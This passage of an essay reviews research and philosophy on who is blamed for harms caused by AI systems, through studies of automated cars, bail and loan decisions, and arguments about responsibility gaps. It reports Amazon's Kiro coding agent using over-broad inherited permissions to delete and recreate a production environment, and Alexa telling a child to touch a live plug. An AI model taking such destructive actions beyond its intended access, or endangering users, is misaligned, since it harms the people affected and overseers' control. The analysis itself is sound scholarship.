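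Competence does not seem to explain the gap. Awad, Levine and colleagues reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, that participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent. Participants also gave some blame to the person inside a fully automated car, who was not driving.

### A machine with nobody beside it

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) appear to contradict this in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, they found that people blamed automated cars *more* than human drivers for the same mistakes. The gap was about five points out of 100, by a rough calculation from the second study's figures.

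Franklin and colleagues expected people to blame human and machine drivers less in situations that are hard for that kind of driver. A person may struggle with a complex situation, such as a drunk pedestrian jumping into the road, while a machine may struggle with a novel one, such as having to cross a line illegally to get round a stationary vehicle. Participants did blame both kinds of driver less in complex and novel situations than in simple ones. But they blamed the machine more than the human even in novel situations, which may be harder for the machine.

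Differences in design probably explain most of the conflict. Franklin and colleagues' participants each judged a single driver, human or machine, and nobody else in the car could have prevented the crash. In the stories where Awad and Levine found less blame for the machine, a human had also made a mistake. People may hold automated cars to a high standard and still blame a human first when there is one. Awad and Levine's second study fits this, because the machine scored 76 as the only driver, but 60 with a human backup and 49 as the backup to a human.

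The two papers also used different stories, so they do not isolate this explanation. A better test would describe one mistake by an automated car and vary only whether a person in the front seat had also failed to brake.

### Taking over at the last moment

Avery's studies concern a human who has just taken over from a machine. In the first, 30 jury-eligible people read about 16 accidents in which an AI had been driving and told the human to take over before the crash. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning both were equally at fault.

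The average answer was 12.5. Avery varied how often the human got to drive, how difficult the situation was and how long before the crash the human took over, but the average stayed below 28 in every version. It was reasonable to blame the human in versions where they had been driving for half an hour or more, but in others they had only moments or minutes. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay vigilant and take over immediately when the automation fails.

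Two more groups of 30 chose between the driver and the AI's developers, or between the driver and the company that created it. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so naming the people behind the AI hardly reduced the driver's share of the blame. Avery suggests that developers escape blame because they did their work long before the accident, and because there are many of them and no single person to single out. He thinks people would have to find the AI at fault before they traced that fault back to its makers. In a related problem called blame leakage, when people can no longer blame the AI, they shift the blame they first gave it to the user or the victim rather than the deployer.

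Distance is probably not the only reason the developers in Avery's study got so little blame. Avery told participants that the AI had been proven in testing and on real roads, which suggests that the company had been careful. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an equally distant developer heavily when they read that it had ignored or skipped safety tests.

Avery also asked 35 people about related ideas, including blame, causation and legal liability, and got similar answers for each. He takes this as a sign that people merge these ideas after an accident. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

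### An AI partner or a human one

A driver who has just taken the wheel might get most of the blame whether a person or a machine was driving before. To test whether the machine makes a difference, a researcher needs to compare it with a human in the same role, as Avery did in a story about a judge.

In this story, a judge set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man charged with assault and battery, when $5,000 would have been more usual. He could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed. The judge had followed advice from either an AI or a human expert, both described as extremely good at the task. On average, participants put more of the blame on the judge when the advice came from the AI. On a scale where 0 meant the judge was definitely at fault and 50 meant both were equally at fault, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert. The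 judge had the same duty to review the case in both versions, so participants were not just applying a rule that the final decision-maker is responsible.

The difference was significant (p = 0.02), but only 130 people took part. The four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* are much larger. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. The bank found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or approving loans that people could not repay, but nothing showed which member was at fault. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee themselves.

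| Study | Whose responsibility | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | One's own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee's | 51.4 | 65.6 | 14.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | One's own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
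| 4 | One's own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

Nyilasy and colleagues give the average for serious harm with an AI teammate as 65.6 in one place and 64.6 in another, so that difference may be 13.2. With either figure, participants gave the human a larger share of the responsibility in every comparison when the teammate was an AI. The effect was about the same size whether the error was a wrong file number, which only made another team work overtime, or the team had falsified clients' financial information.

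The results are impressively consistent, but participants used the slider to divide a fixed total, so the human's larger share may only reflect a reluctance to hold an AI responsible. Awad and Levine's separate ratings suggest that this reluctance is at least part of the explanation, since it was the machine's blame that changed. Avery's main scale has the same limitation as the slider.

Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the first study, answers were more widely spread with an AI teammate (a standard deviation of 33 points) than with a human one (24). With two humans and no evidence, an answer near the middle is natural. With an AI, some participants probably put nearly all the blame on the human and others nearly all of it on the machine.

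All four studies used the same imaginary bank, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them by publicly committing to their methods and analyses in advance. Participants could not blame the company that built the AI, or the bank for using it for loans. Someone who thought the developer was mostly at fault had to choose between the clerk and the AI. The results therefore show who gets more of the blame within the team, but not whether an AI makes people blame the clerk more than they blame its developer.

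### Why the machine gets less

Avery thinks people look for someone capable of being morally at fault. His participants rated the judge at 63 out of 100 for moral capacity, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18. They also assigned more of the fault to those they rated higher, but the relationship was weak. The reported significance level implies that moral capacity explained only about 2% of the variation in fault.

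Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their result to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see a workplace AI as following instructions within fixed limits and a human colleague as able to question or override a decision. In their second study, participants rated the human as having more of the autonomy when the teammate was an AI, and in a mediation analysis this accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility. In the fourth study, participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but this did not account for any of the extra responsibility.

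An AI that seems to have little freedom gets less blame in these studies, much as the AI in the bank-hacking story did when it was following orders. But the evidence is weaker than it looks that autonomy affects blame here and mind attribution does not. Nyilasy and colleagues had participants use the same kind of slider to divide both autonomy and responsibility between the two teammates, so people who tended to push one slider towards the human may have done the same with the other. They measured mind attribution on an ordinary scale from 1 to 7, and only for the teammate. They also never tested the two explanations against each other in the same study. A fairer test would ask the same participants about both in the same way.

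The Max Planck Institute for Human Development suggests a similar explanation for Awad and Levine's results, that the public does not yet see an automated car as an agent that can decide freely. If so, the human's larger share of the blame may shrink as AI systems come to seem more independent.

People may blame the human more partly because they don't know how hard it is to take over from a machine. Avery repeated the bail story with 80 people and told half of them about research on this problem. The average score was 38.3 among those who weren't told, which put more fault on the judge, and 49.4 among those who were, which is almost an equal split. This is encouraging, but Avery told the second group explicitly that such arrangements set the human up to fail, so some of them may have given the answer they thought was expected.

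### Excuses for oneself

People took more responsibility on themselves when their partner was an AI, which is surprising because a machine seems easy to blame. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, conclude that people do use AI as an excuse. In three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants, people judged themselves more leniently than others for the same wrongdoing involving an AI. They were also more lenient towards members of their own group than towards outsiders.

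In the first study, 391 Americans imagined that they, or someone called Alex, owned a self-driving Tesla. The owner chose its "Assertive" driving mode, and the car hit a pedestrian. Participants gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0 on a scale from −50 to 50, where lower numbers meant a harsher judgment. They also rated the car's agency at 3.9 out of 7 when it was their own and 3.5 when it was Alex's.

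Both differences are small, and participants still judged themselves harshly. Dong and Bocian's subtitle states that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own but not others' transgressions. In this study, however, they measured the car's responsibility only indirectly, through questions about its agency, such as how well it could feel what was happening around it.

Another result fits poorly with the idea that people were shifting responsibility to the car. When the owner chose the gentler "Chill" mode and the car avoided an accident, participants judged themselves slightly more positively than Alex. If they thought their own car was more responsible, they should have given themselves less credit than Alex. People may just have thought better of themselves, and of a car they imagined owning. The second study provides stronger evidence of shifted responsibility, because Dong and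 Bocian varied the AI's responsibility experimentally, and they report that this responsibility could explain the leniency.

Different comparisons explain most of the conflict with Nyilasy and colleagues. Dong and Bocian compared oneself with another person, while Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compared an AI partner with a human one. The fourth bank study made both comparisons. Participants with an AI teammate took 8.5 points less responsibility than they gave another employee in the same position, so they did favour themselves at the AI's expense. With a human teammate, the gap was 9.8 points. Participants were therefore about as ready to blame a colleague as an AI, and this self-serving difference came on top of the general tendency to hold humans more responsible than AI.

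The remaining difference may depend on what the human did. The Tesla owner chose an aggressive setting and then left the driving to the car, so the owner had a clear choice to excuse and the machine carried out the harmful act. The bank employees had no identified mistake to excuse. In both cases, participants only imagined being at fault, whereas an employee who could lose a job over a bad loan has a much stronger reason to blame the software.

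### Amazon and "user error"

Stanford's leaders blamed their algorithm in 2020, but Amazon has done the opposite. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, was involved. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

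Amazon rejected this account of the December outage. A spokesperson attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

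Access controls seem to have played a part. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needed approval from two people before making changes, but it had inherited its operator's higher permissions, and a configuration error gave it more access than intended. An engineer with the same access could presumably have deleted the system by hand.

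But this does not rule out the AI as a cause. The permissions allowed the deletion, and Kiro reportedly chose it. "User error" also doesn't identify who made the mistake. It could have been the engineer who ran the tool, whoever set up its permissions or the managers who decided how much checking it needed. Amazon developed and deployed Kiro and employed the user, so the phrase places the fault inside the company but away from the product. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, so it had a commercial reason to protect the tool's reputation.

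Whether the engineers were a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that they could have stopped it. If the outages were "entirely foreseeable", as the same employee said, managers could have foreseen them too. The company had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking whether they did. After the December outage, it introduced mandatory peer review and staff training. These changes to how the company supervises its tools suggest that more had gone wrong than one user's mistake.

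## The argument that autonomous machines leave a responsibility gap

Amazon blamed its outage on "user error", which somebody at the company presumably made. Some philosophers argue that AI systems can also cause harm for which nobody is to blame, even when all the facts are known. They call this a responsibility gap.

### How the argument goes

Matthias (2004) introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap*, which starts from how programmers' work has changed. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect it, find an error and correct it. But an engineer who trains a neural network cannot look up what it has learned, because the information is spread across many numerical weights. She can only test the network. If the machine keeps learning after it is sold, it may stop behaving as it did in her tests.

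One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift learns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making some errors. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, an option he considers unrealistic, or accept that they will do things for which no one is responsible.

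In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that correctly identifies enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, a court would try the pilot for a war crime. But the programmers could neither predict nor control the decision, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing a machine seems to make no sense. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

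The combined argument has five steps:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some harms caused by learning systems, no human had enough control or foresight.
3. The machine is not morally responsible either.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for these harms.
5. Even so, someone seems to owe the victims an answer.

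Without the last step, there would be no responsibility gap, even if no one were responsible. Kiener (2024) points out in *AI and Responsibility* that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody thinks anything is missing. Matthias also accepts that some accidents are no one's fault and that society bears the loss. In his example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

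Sparrow argues that a death in war is different because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. If an army kills people and no one accepts responsibility, he says, it treats them "like vermin".

### Two test cases

Kiener's article includes two cases that are useful for testing the argument. In the first, a real case, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Doing so could have burned her severely or caused her to lose a limb.

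The second case is invented. Carol leads the engineers who build the neural networks for a self-driving car, and she tests the networks as rigorously as anyone could expect. An anomaly in how the car processes data makes it speed up and crash. Dan, who operates the car, has chosen settings that would have caused the crash even without the anomaly, but he doesn't know this and is not at fault. Let us also assume that no competent test could have revealed the anomaly.

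Most people would probably suspect that somebody at Amazon was to blame for the penny but would hesitate to blame Carol or Dan for the crash. An account of responsibility for AI should explain this difference.

### Missing culprits and unknown ones

A responsibility gap is easily confused with not knowing who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies (2025)*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates the second with the example of stepping in chewing gum on the street. Whoever dropped the gum is at fault, and the only problem is finding that person, who is long gone.

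Another related problem is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to say how much responsibility each bears. The chapter's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship's designers had not fitted the lights it needed. This was not a responsibility gap, because several people were at fault.

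Responsibility gaps are not always easy to distinguish from problems of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that large organisations can produce real responsibility gaps even without AI. A self-driving car may depend on a driver, a carmaker, several software suppliers, data from other drivers and at least three public agencies. A death is a problem of many hands if several of them were careless, but there may be nobody to blame if each took reasonable care and the combination still killed someone.

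An outsider cannot tell whether the culprit is unknown or does not exist. The girl's parents could hardly have known which of Amazon's teams to blame for the penny, but at least one team may still have been at fault. We know that there is no culprit in Carol and Dan's case only because that is part of the story. A company therefore has an interest in claiming that there is no culprit when the culprit is merely unknown. Stanford's leaders did something similar when they blamed their algorithm.

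### Control and foresight

The most direct objection to the argument is that developers can foresee the kind of harm their system might do, even if they can't foresee the particular case. They also decide whether to release the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares developers to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but she knew she might have one and chose to drive anyway, so she is still responsible.

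This objection works well for the penny case. Anyone who puts a voice assistant into homes with children can foresee that it might suggest something dangerous, even without having thought of pennies and plugs. Amazon also chose to release Alexa and could limit what it suggests. It can therefore be responsible without having controlled the conversation itself.

Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote. He argues that a manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts work almost perfectly, but that this statistic does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one. This is a weak reply, because people often blame others on the basis of statistical risks. They blame a drunk driver, for example, even though he does not know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone.

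In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a risky lift without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it may well be the main one for a victim. Matthias now seems more concerned with companies than with the limits of prediction. He told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

However, knowingly taking a risk cannot be enough for blame. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill cyclists, so if that were enough, a careful driver whose brakes failed without warning would be as responsible as the driver with epilepsy. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy because the risk was unreasonable. Carol knew that self-driving cars sometimes crash, but if hers was safer than a human driver and she tested it as well as anyone could, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

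*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* does allow for a gap when the consequences of using a system are unforeseeable. This exception would not cover Carol and Dan, because a crash is a foreseeable kind of harm even when its cause is not. The chapter also defines responsible people as fitting candidates for punishment, who need not be punished. It still seems unfair to make Carol a candidate.

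The chapter also identifies the user as the most obvious culprit, such as the occupant of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist. By the same reasoning, the parents who put Alexa in their home would be the first people to blame for the penny incident. They could have known that voice assistants make mistakes, but Amazon knew much more about the risk and could do much more to reduce it. Elish's work on moral crumple zones is a good reason to be wary of blaming the nearest person so quickly.

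### What child soldiers show

Sparrow answers the point about foresight differently. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and that the same goes for today's weapons. But the autonomous weapons he imagines would choose their own targets for their own reasons. Holding their programmers responsible, he argues, would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do once they have left home.

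Sparrow does not think machines can be held responsible for their actions the way grown-up children can, so he also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them, and their commanders do not fully control what they do. He argues that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

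*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example to argue the opposite, that most people would hold the officer responsible. This seems right, but probably because it is wrong to give a child a gun. The example shows that people can be to blame for what someone outside their control does if it was wrong to put that person in a position to do it, but not that they would be to blame if the decision had been reasonable. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

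A human can be responsible for a machine's action either because they were careless in building or testing it, or because they should not have released it at all. Neither applies to Carol and Dan if putting the car on the road was a reasonable decision.

### Language-model agents

Philosophers developed these arguments mainly with weapons, cars and learning robots in mind. The arguments apply a little differently to AI agents built on language models, such as Amazon's Kiro. Matthias worried mainly about machines that keep learning while people use them. The model in such an agent usually stays the same between updates, so its developers can test the version they will release.

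On the other hand, people give these agents all kinds of tasks, and the agents can use other software to carry them out, so developers can test only a tiny fraction of what might happen. This makes particular errors harder to foresee, but not necessarily kinds of error. For example, developers can easily foresee that an agent with permission to delete things might delete the wrong thing.

What people ought to foresee also changes over time. The first developer whose voice assistant gives a child a dangerous dare might claim to be surprised, but no other developer can claim that after the case has been in the news. If so, the responsibility gap for a particular kind of failure should shrink as incidents become public, although new kinds of agent may fail in new ways.

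Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed the developer that had skimped on tests, so most people would probably not accept ignorance as an excuse from a company that could have checked for problems.

### Could the machine be responsible?

If a machine could be morally responsible, there would be no gap even when every human was blameless. Sparrow thinks an agent can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. He doubts machines will ever suffer in this way. If they did, he thinks sending them to war would be no better than sending human soldiers.

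Most philosophers agree that today's machines are not responsible. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) list the usual reasons, which are that machines lack sentience, consciousness, understanding or the ability to act for reasons of their own. They also warn that people and institutions could avoid their own responsibility by talking about transferring it to AI.

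Companies are a slight problem for this position, because many people think a company can be to blame even though it has no feelings apart from those of its members. Porter and colleagues respond by treating a company's responsibility as ultimately that of the individuals in it. A machine has no members, but people build and direct it, and its actions might be traced to them in a similar way.

According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Sven Nyholm compares an AI system and the people in charge of it to a subordinate and a boss. The subordinate really does act, but on the boss's behalf, and the boss can be responsible for the result without controlling every step. Other philosophers compare them to trained animals and their owners.

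In the penny case, this comparison suggests looking to Amazon, which decides what Alexa is for and can correct it. The comparison is less useful for the crash. A boss who trained and supervised an employee properly is not usually to blame for a mistake that no supervision could have prevented, and the same would be true of Carol. Nyholm's model helps us identify the humans whose conduct we should examine, but they aren't blameworthy if they did nothing wrong.

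*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) argues that people can hold AI systems themselves responsible in a limited sense, though Tigard admits that this falls short of the responsibility we attribute to people. He notes that we already fine companies, even though a company is unlikely to respond to punishment as a person would. An AI system might likewise learn from sanctions.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, replies to this kind of proposal that retraining a machine, like retraining a dangerous dog, may change its behaviour but isn't blame. Retraining could well stop Alexa from suggesting the penny again, or Carol's car from speeding up. But the girl's parents would probably also want to know why it happened, and retraining wouldn't explain that. This leaves open whether blaming a machine could serve some other purpose.

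### Does there have to be a culprit?

According to Danaher, Tigard has argued that there is no responsibility gap. On this view, if we can trace a harm to a human, someone is responsible. If we can't, there is no suitable target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every harm must have a culprit, but a weaker one to Sparrow's point about grieving relatives, who want an explanation. They can reasonably ask Carol what happened, even if they are wrong to insist that she is to blame for the crash.

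Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, defend a similar position by comparing AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this and could accept the same from AI, provided that the technology lowers overall risk, minimizes the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what needs to be shown. There are established standards of reasonable care for bridges, but people still dispute whether and how such standards can be set for AI. This is a serious practical problem for the case of Carol and Dan, which assumes that Carol tested her system as rigorously as anyone could expect. In real life, people would disagree about how much to expect, and her employer would benefit from a low standard. Some apparent gaps may therefore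 exist only because nobody has yet decided what developers must do.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives another argument that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Holding people responsible serves to prevent further harm and show respect for the victim, and there are other ways to do both. A programmer can correct the system, and a funeral can honour the dead. But a funeral does not tell the relatives why someone died, so it does not provide what Sparrow thinks they are owed.

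### Too many people responsible

Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He builds on an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer, in which he acknowledges his part, explains what happened and assures them that he took care.

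Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener argues that a person can be answerable for harm without being at fault, drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason for doing something remains after we fail to do it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver's obligation to avoid hitting people remains even after he hits someone despite taking every care. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the victim's parents.

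Carol and Dan both meet the two conditions, because each did something that was enough to cause the crash and each had an obligation to guard against crashes. In a more realistic case, many other people would meet them too, including testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators. Kiener thinks that even a small contribution is enough, though it may make the duty to answer less pressing. Someone is not answerable for the crash if their error would have caused it but another person's error caused it first.

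A person does not become less answerable because more people are involved. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If Zimmerman is right, there is reason to doubt studies that have participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the parties.

When so many people are answerable, it is impractical to demand an answer from all of them, but arbitrary and unfair to pick out only a few. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener's account makes this more plausible, because a volunteer who was already answerable is not creating responsibility out of nothing.

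### Has the gap been filled?

Kiener somewhat changes the question. The original argument was mainly about who is to blame, and he agrees that Carol and Dan are not. He replies that once there is a fair and workable way of making people answer, anyone who still sees a gap must explain why we would also need blame. This is a good reply in the crash case, because there is nothing to blame anyone for. In the penny case, an answer might reveal that someone at Amazon had been careless, and Kiener accepts that blame could then be appropriate.

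His account also relies heavily on the example of the lorry driver. David Shoemaker, another philosopher, denies that the driver is answerable, because the death does not reflect any judgment the driver made. One could agree with Shoemaker and still think the driver would be callous to shrug, as a bystander would be. Kiener says his argument is not conclusive. The argument also seems weaker for people further from the harm. If a regulator who had updated one safety standard years earlier did not contact the family, few people would find this as shocking as the driver's silence.

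Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate over AI repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially about the importance of reactive attitudes (feelings such as resentment and gratitude). This may explain why new examples involving AI rarely settle the debate. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment will see a gap in the case of Carol and Dan, while someone who thinks it is mainly about answering for what happened will not.

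### Responsible as a parent is responsible

Goetze uses a different argument to reach a conclusion close to Kiener's. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up, even though they did not pour the gravy and may have raised the child well. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand what being a parent involves.

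Goetze calls the parents' connection to the act moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with their AI systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training has succeeded. When a system does harm, they should therefore apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where possible and change the system, even if they were not at fault.

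Goetze's account gives sensible results in both test cases. The girl's family is owed an explanation and a correction whether or not anyone at Amazon was careless, and Carol owes the crash victims the same. The account also covers praise, since developers with no connection to what their systems do could not take credit for the good results either. Goetze worries that developers may exploit the confusion by accepting praise for their systems while refusing to put the harm right.

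Goetze also argues, less convincingly, that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. An engineer who cares little about her work would then seem to owe victims less than a devoted one, which can't be right. Goetze's better reason is that developers are usually in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. This holds however they feel about their jobs, and it applies equally to managers who decide what the developers have time to test.

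### Four different gaps

The argument from control and foresight is about blame, but people also use "responsibility gap" when something other than blame is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, and the two test cases give different results for each.

| Gap | What is missing | The penny | The crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Probably no gap, since the danger was foreseeable | A gap, if everyone really took reasonable care |
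| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | Amazon could explain its precautions, but perhaps not why Alexa made this suggestion | Carol could explain her tests, but perhaps not the anomaly |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Hardly arises, because Alexa is a private product | A gap, if a regulator approved software it could not examine |
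| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A gap, if nobody at Amazon saw children's safety as their job | No gap on Carol's side, since she did all she could |

Closing one of these gaps does not necessarily close the others. Kiener would be satisfied if Carol told the victims that she had done her best and that the failure was beyond her control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that people will lose the ability to make sense of what they do. A doctor who uses an AI system to make a diagnosis may be willing to answer a patient's questions and able to explain why she trusted the system, but unable to say how it reached its result.

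Secrecy and outsourcing can cause a public accountability gap even when the software is simple, so the gap may have little to do with machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks, who described private contractors that ran welfare systems for some US states and could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

The active responsibility gap is about what people do before anything goes wrong, so it can also help cause the harm. If nobody at a company thinks child safety is their job, the company still has no excuse, and there is reason to blame whoever organised the work for not giving someone that job.

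Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give a practical reason to worry about the culpability gap. People who build and run AI systems have less incentive to avoid wrong behaviour if they can regularly escape blame for it. This worry applies mainly to excuses that hide carelessness. It applies less to Carol, who has already taken all the care that a threat of blame could have encouraged.

### Gaps that may be welcome

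Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. He had earlier described a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment. His later argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option involves some wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has failed the other.

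Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, hand the decision to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Each has a drawback, and handing over the decision usually moves the burden to another person. A machine could make the choice without feeling any burden. Danaher argues that to gain this advantage, we have to accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result. He does not claim that this is always worthwhile, or that every machine would make tragic choices easier to bear.

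Telling a child to touch a penny to a live plug was not a tragic choice, because nothing of value depended on it. The crash was not one either, because the car was not choosing between victims. Danaher's argument would apply only if the car had to hit one of two people. Even then, Carol's team would have had to decide beforehand how the car should choose, so some of the burden would have moved to them.

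Stanford's vaccine formula comes closer to the tragic choices Danaher describes. Some staff had to wait, and a formula could spare the leaders from choosing between colleagues one by one. But a better formula could have prevented the residents' low ranking. Even if Danaher is right about tragic choices, someone still has to answer for making this one worse than it needed to be.

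## Whether blaming a machine makes sense

Most philosophers think that today's AI systems cannot deserve blame, but participants in many studies have blamed them, at least a little. These participants may be mistaken. But blame may be useful even when its target does not deserve it, in which case it could make sense to blame an AI anyway.

### The retribution gap

According to the responsibility gap argument, nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that AI systems do. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), adds that people will want to punish someone anyway. By retribution he means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it and in proportion to what they did, and not to deter or reform anyone. His argument has six steps:

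1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people want to blame and punish that agent or someone responsible for it. Danaher cites evidence that all human societies punish, that people will bear a cost to punish those who break a group's norms, and that they punish according to desert more than deterrence.
2. Robots will cause more harm as they take on more activities, even if each of them rarely goes wrong.
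3. People will therefore want to blame and punish robots, or their manufacturers and programmers.
4. Neither the robots nor their makers will be fitting targets. Robots lack the mental capacities that culpability requires. Their makers neither intend nor recklessly ignore what the robots learn to do by themselves, and any blame that remains spreads thinly across a large team.
5. If people look for a fitting target and there isn't one, there is a retribution gap.
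6. The spread of robots will therefore create a retribution gap.

Danaher claims only that punishing makers will be harder to justify as robots become more autonomous, not that makers never deserve it. He also thinks retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so there could be a retribution gap without a responsibility gap. If someone at Amazon carelessly failed to stop Alexa from suggesting the penny dare, that person is to blame, but perhaps not enough to deserve the punishment the girl's parents might want.

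A defender of retribution could reply that nothing is missing if nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he thinks the unsatisfied wish to punish could still do damage. People might punish someone who does not deserve it, or lose trust in a legal system that finds nobody to punish. They might also come to care less about retribution, which its opponents might welcome.

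People might instead satisfy the wish to punish by punishing the machine. Danaher's example is Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a BBC sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He objects that we would only be tricking ourselves, and that companies would have a reason to build robots that attract blame. He also doubts that punishing machines would satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers to suffer, and fining the banks did not satisfy them.

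Another proposal is to make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher warns that this can be unfair. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his troops committed, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

### A war crime in three countries

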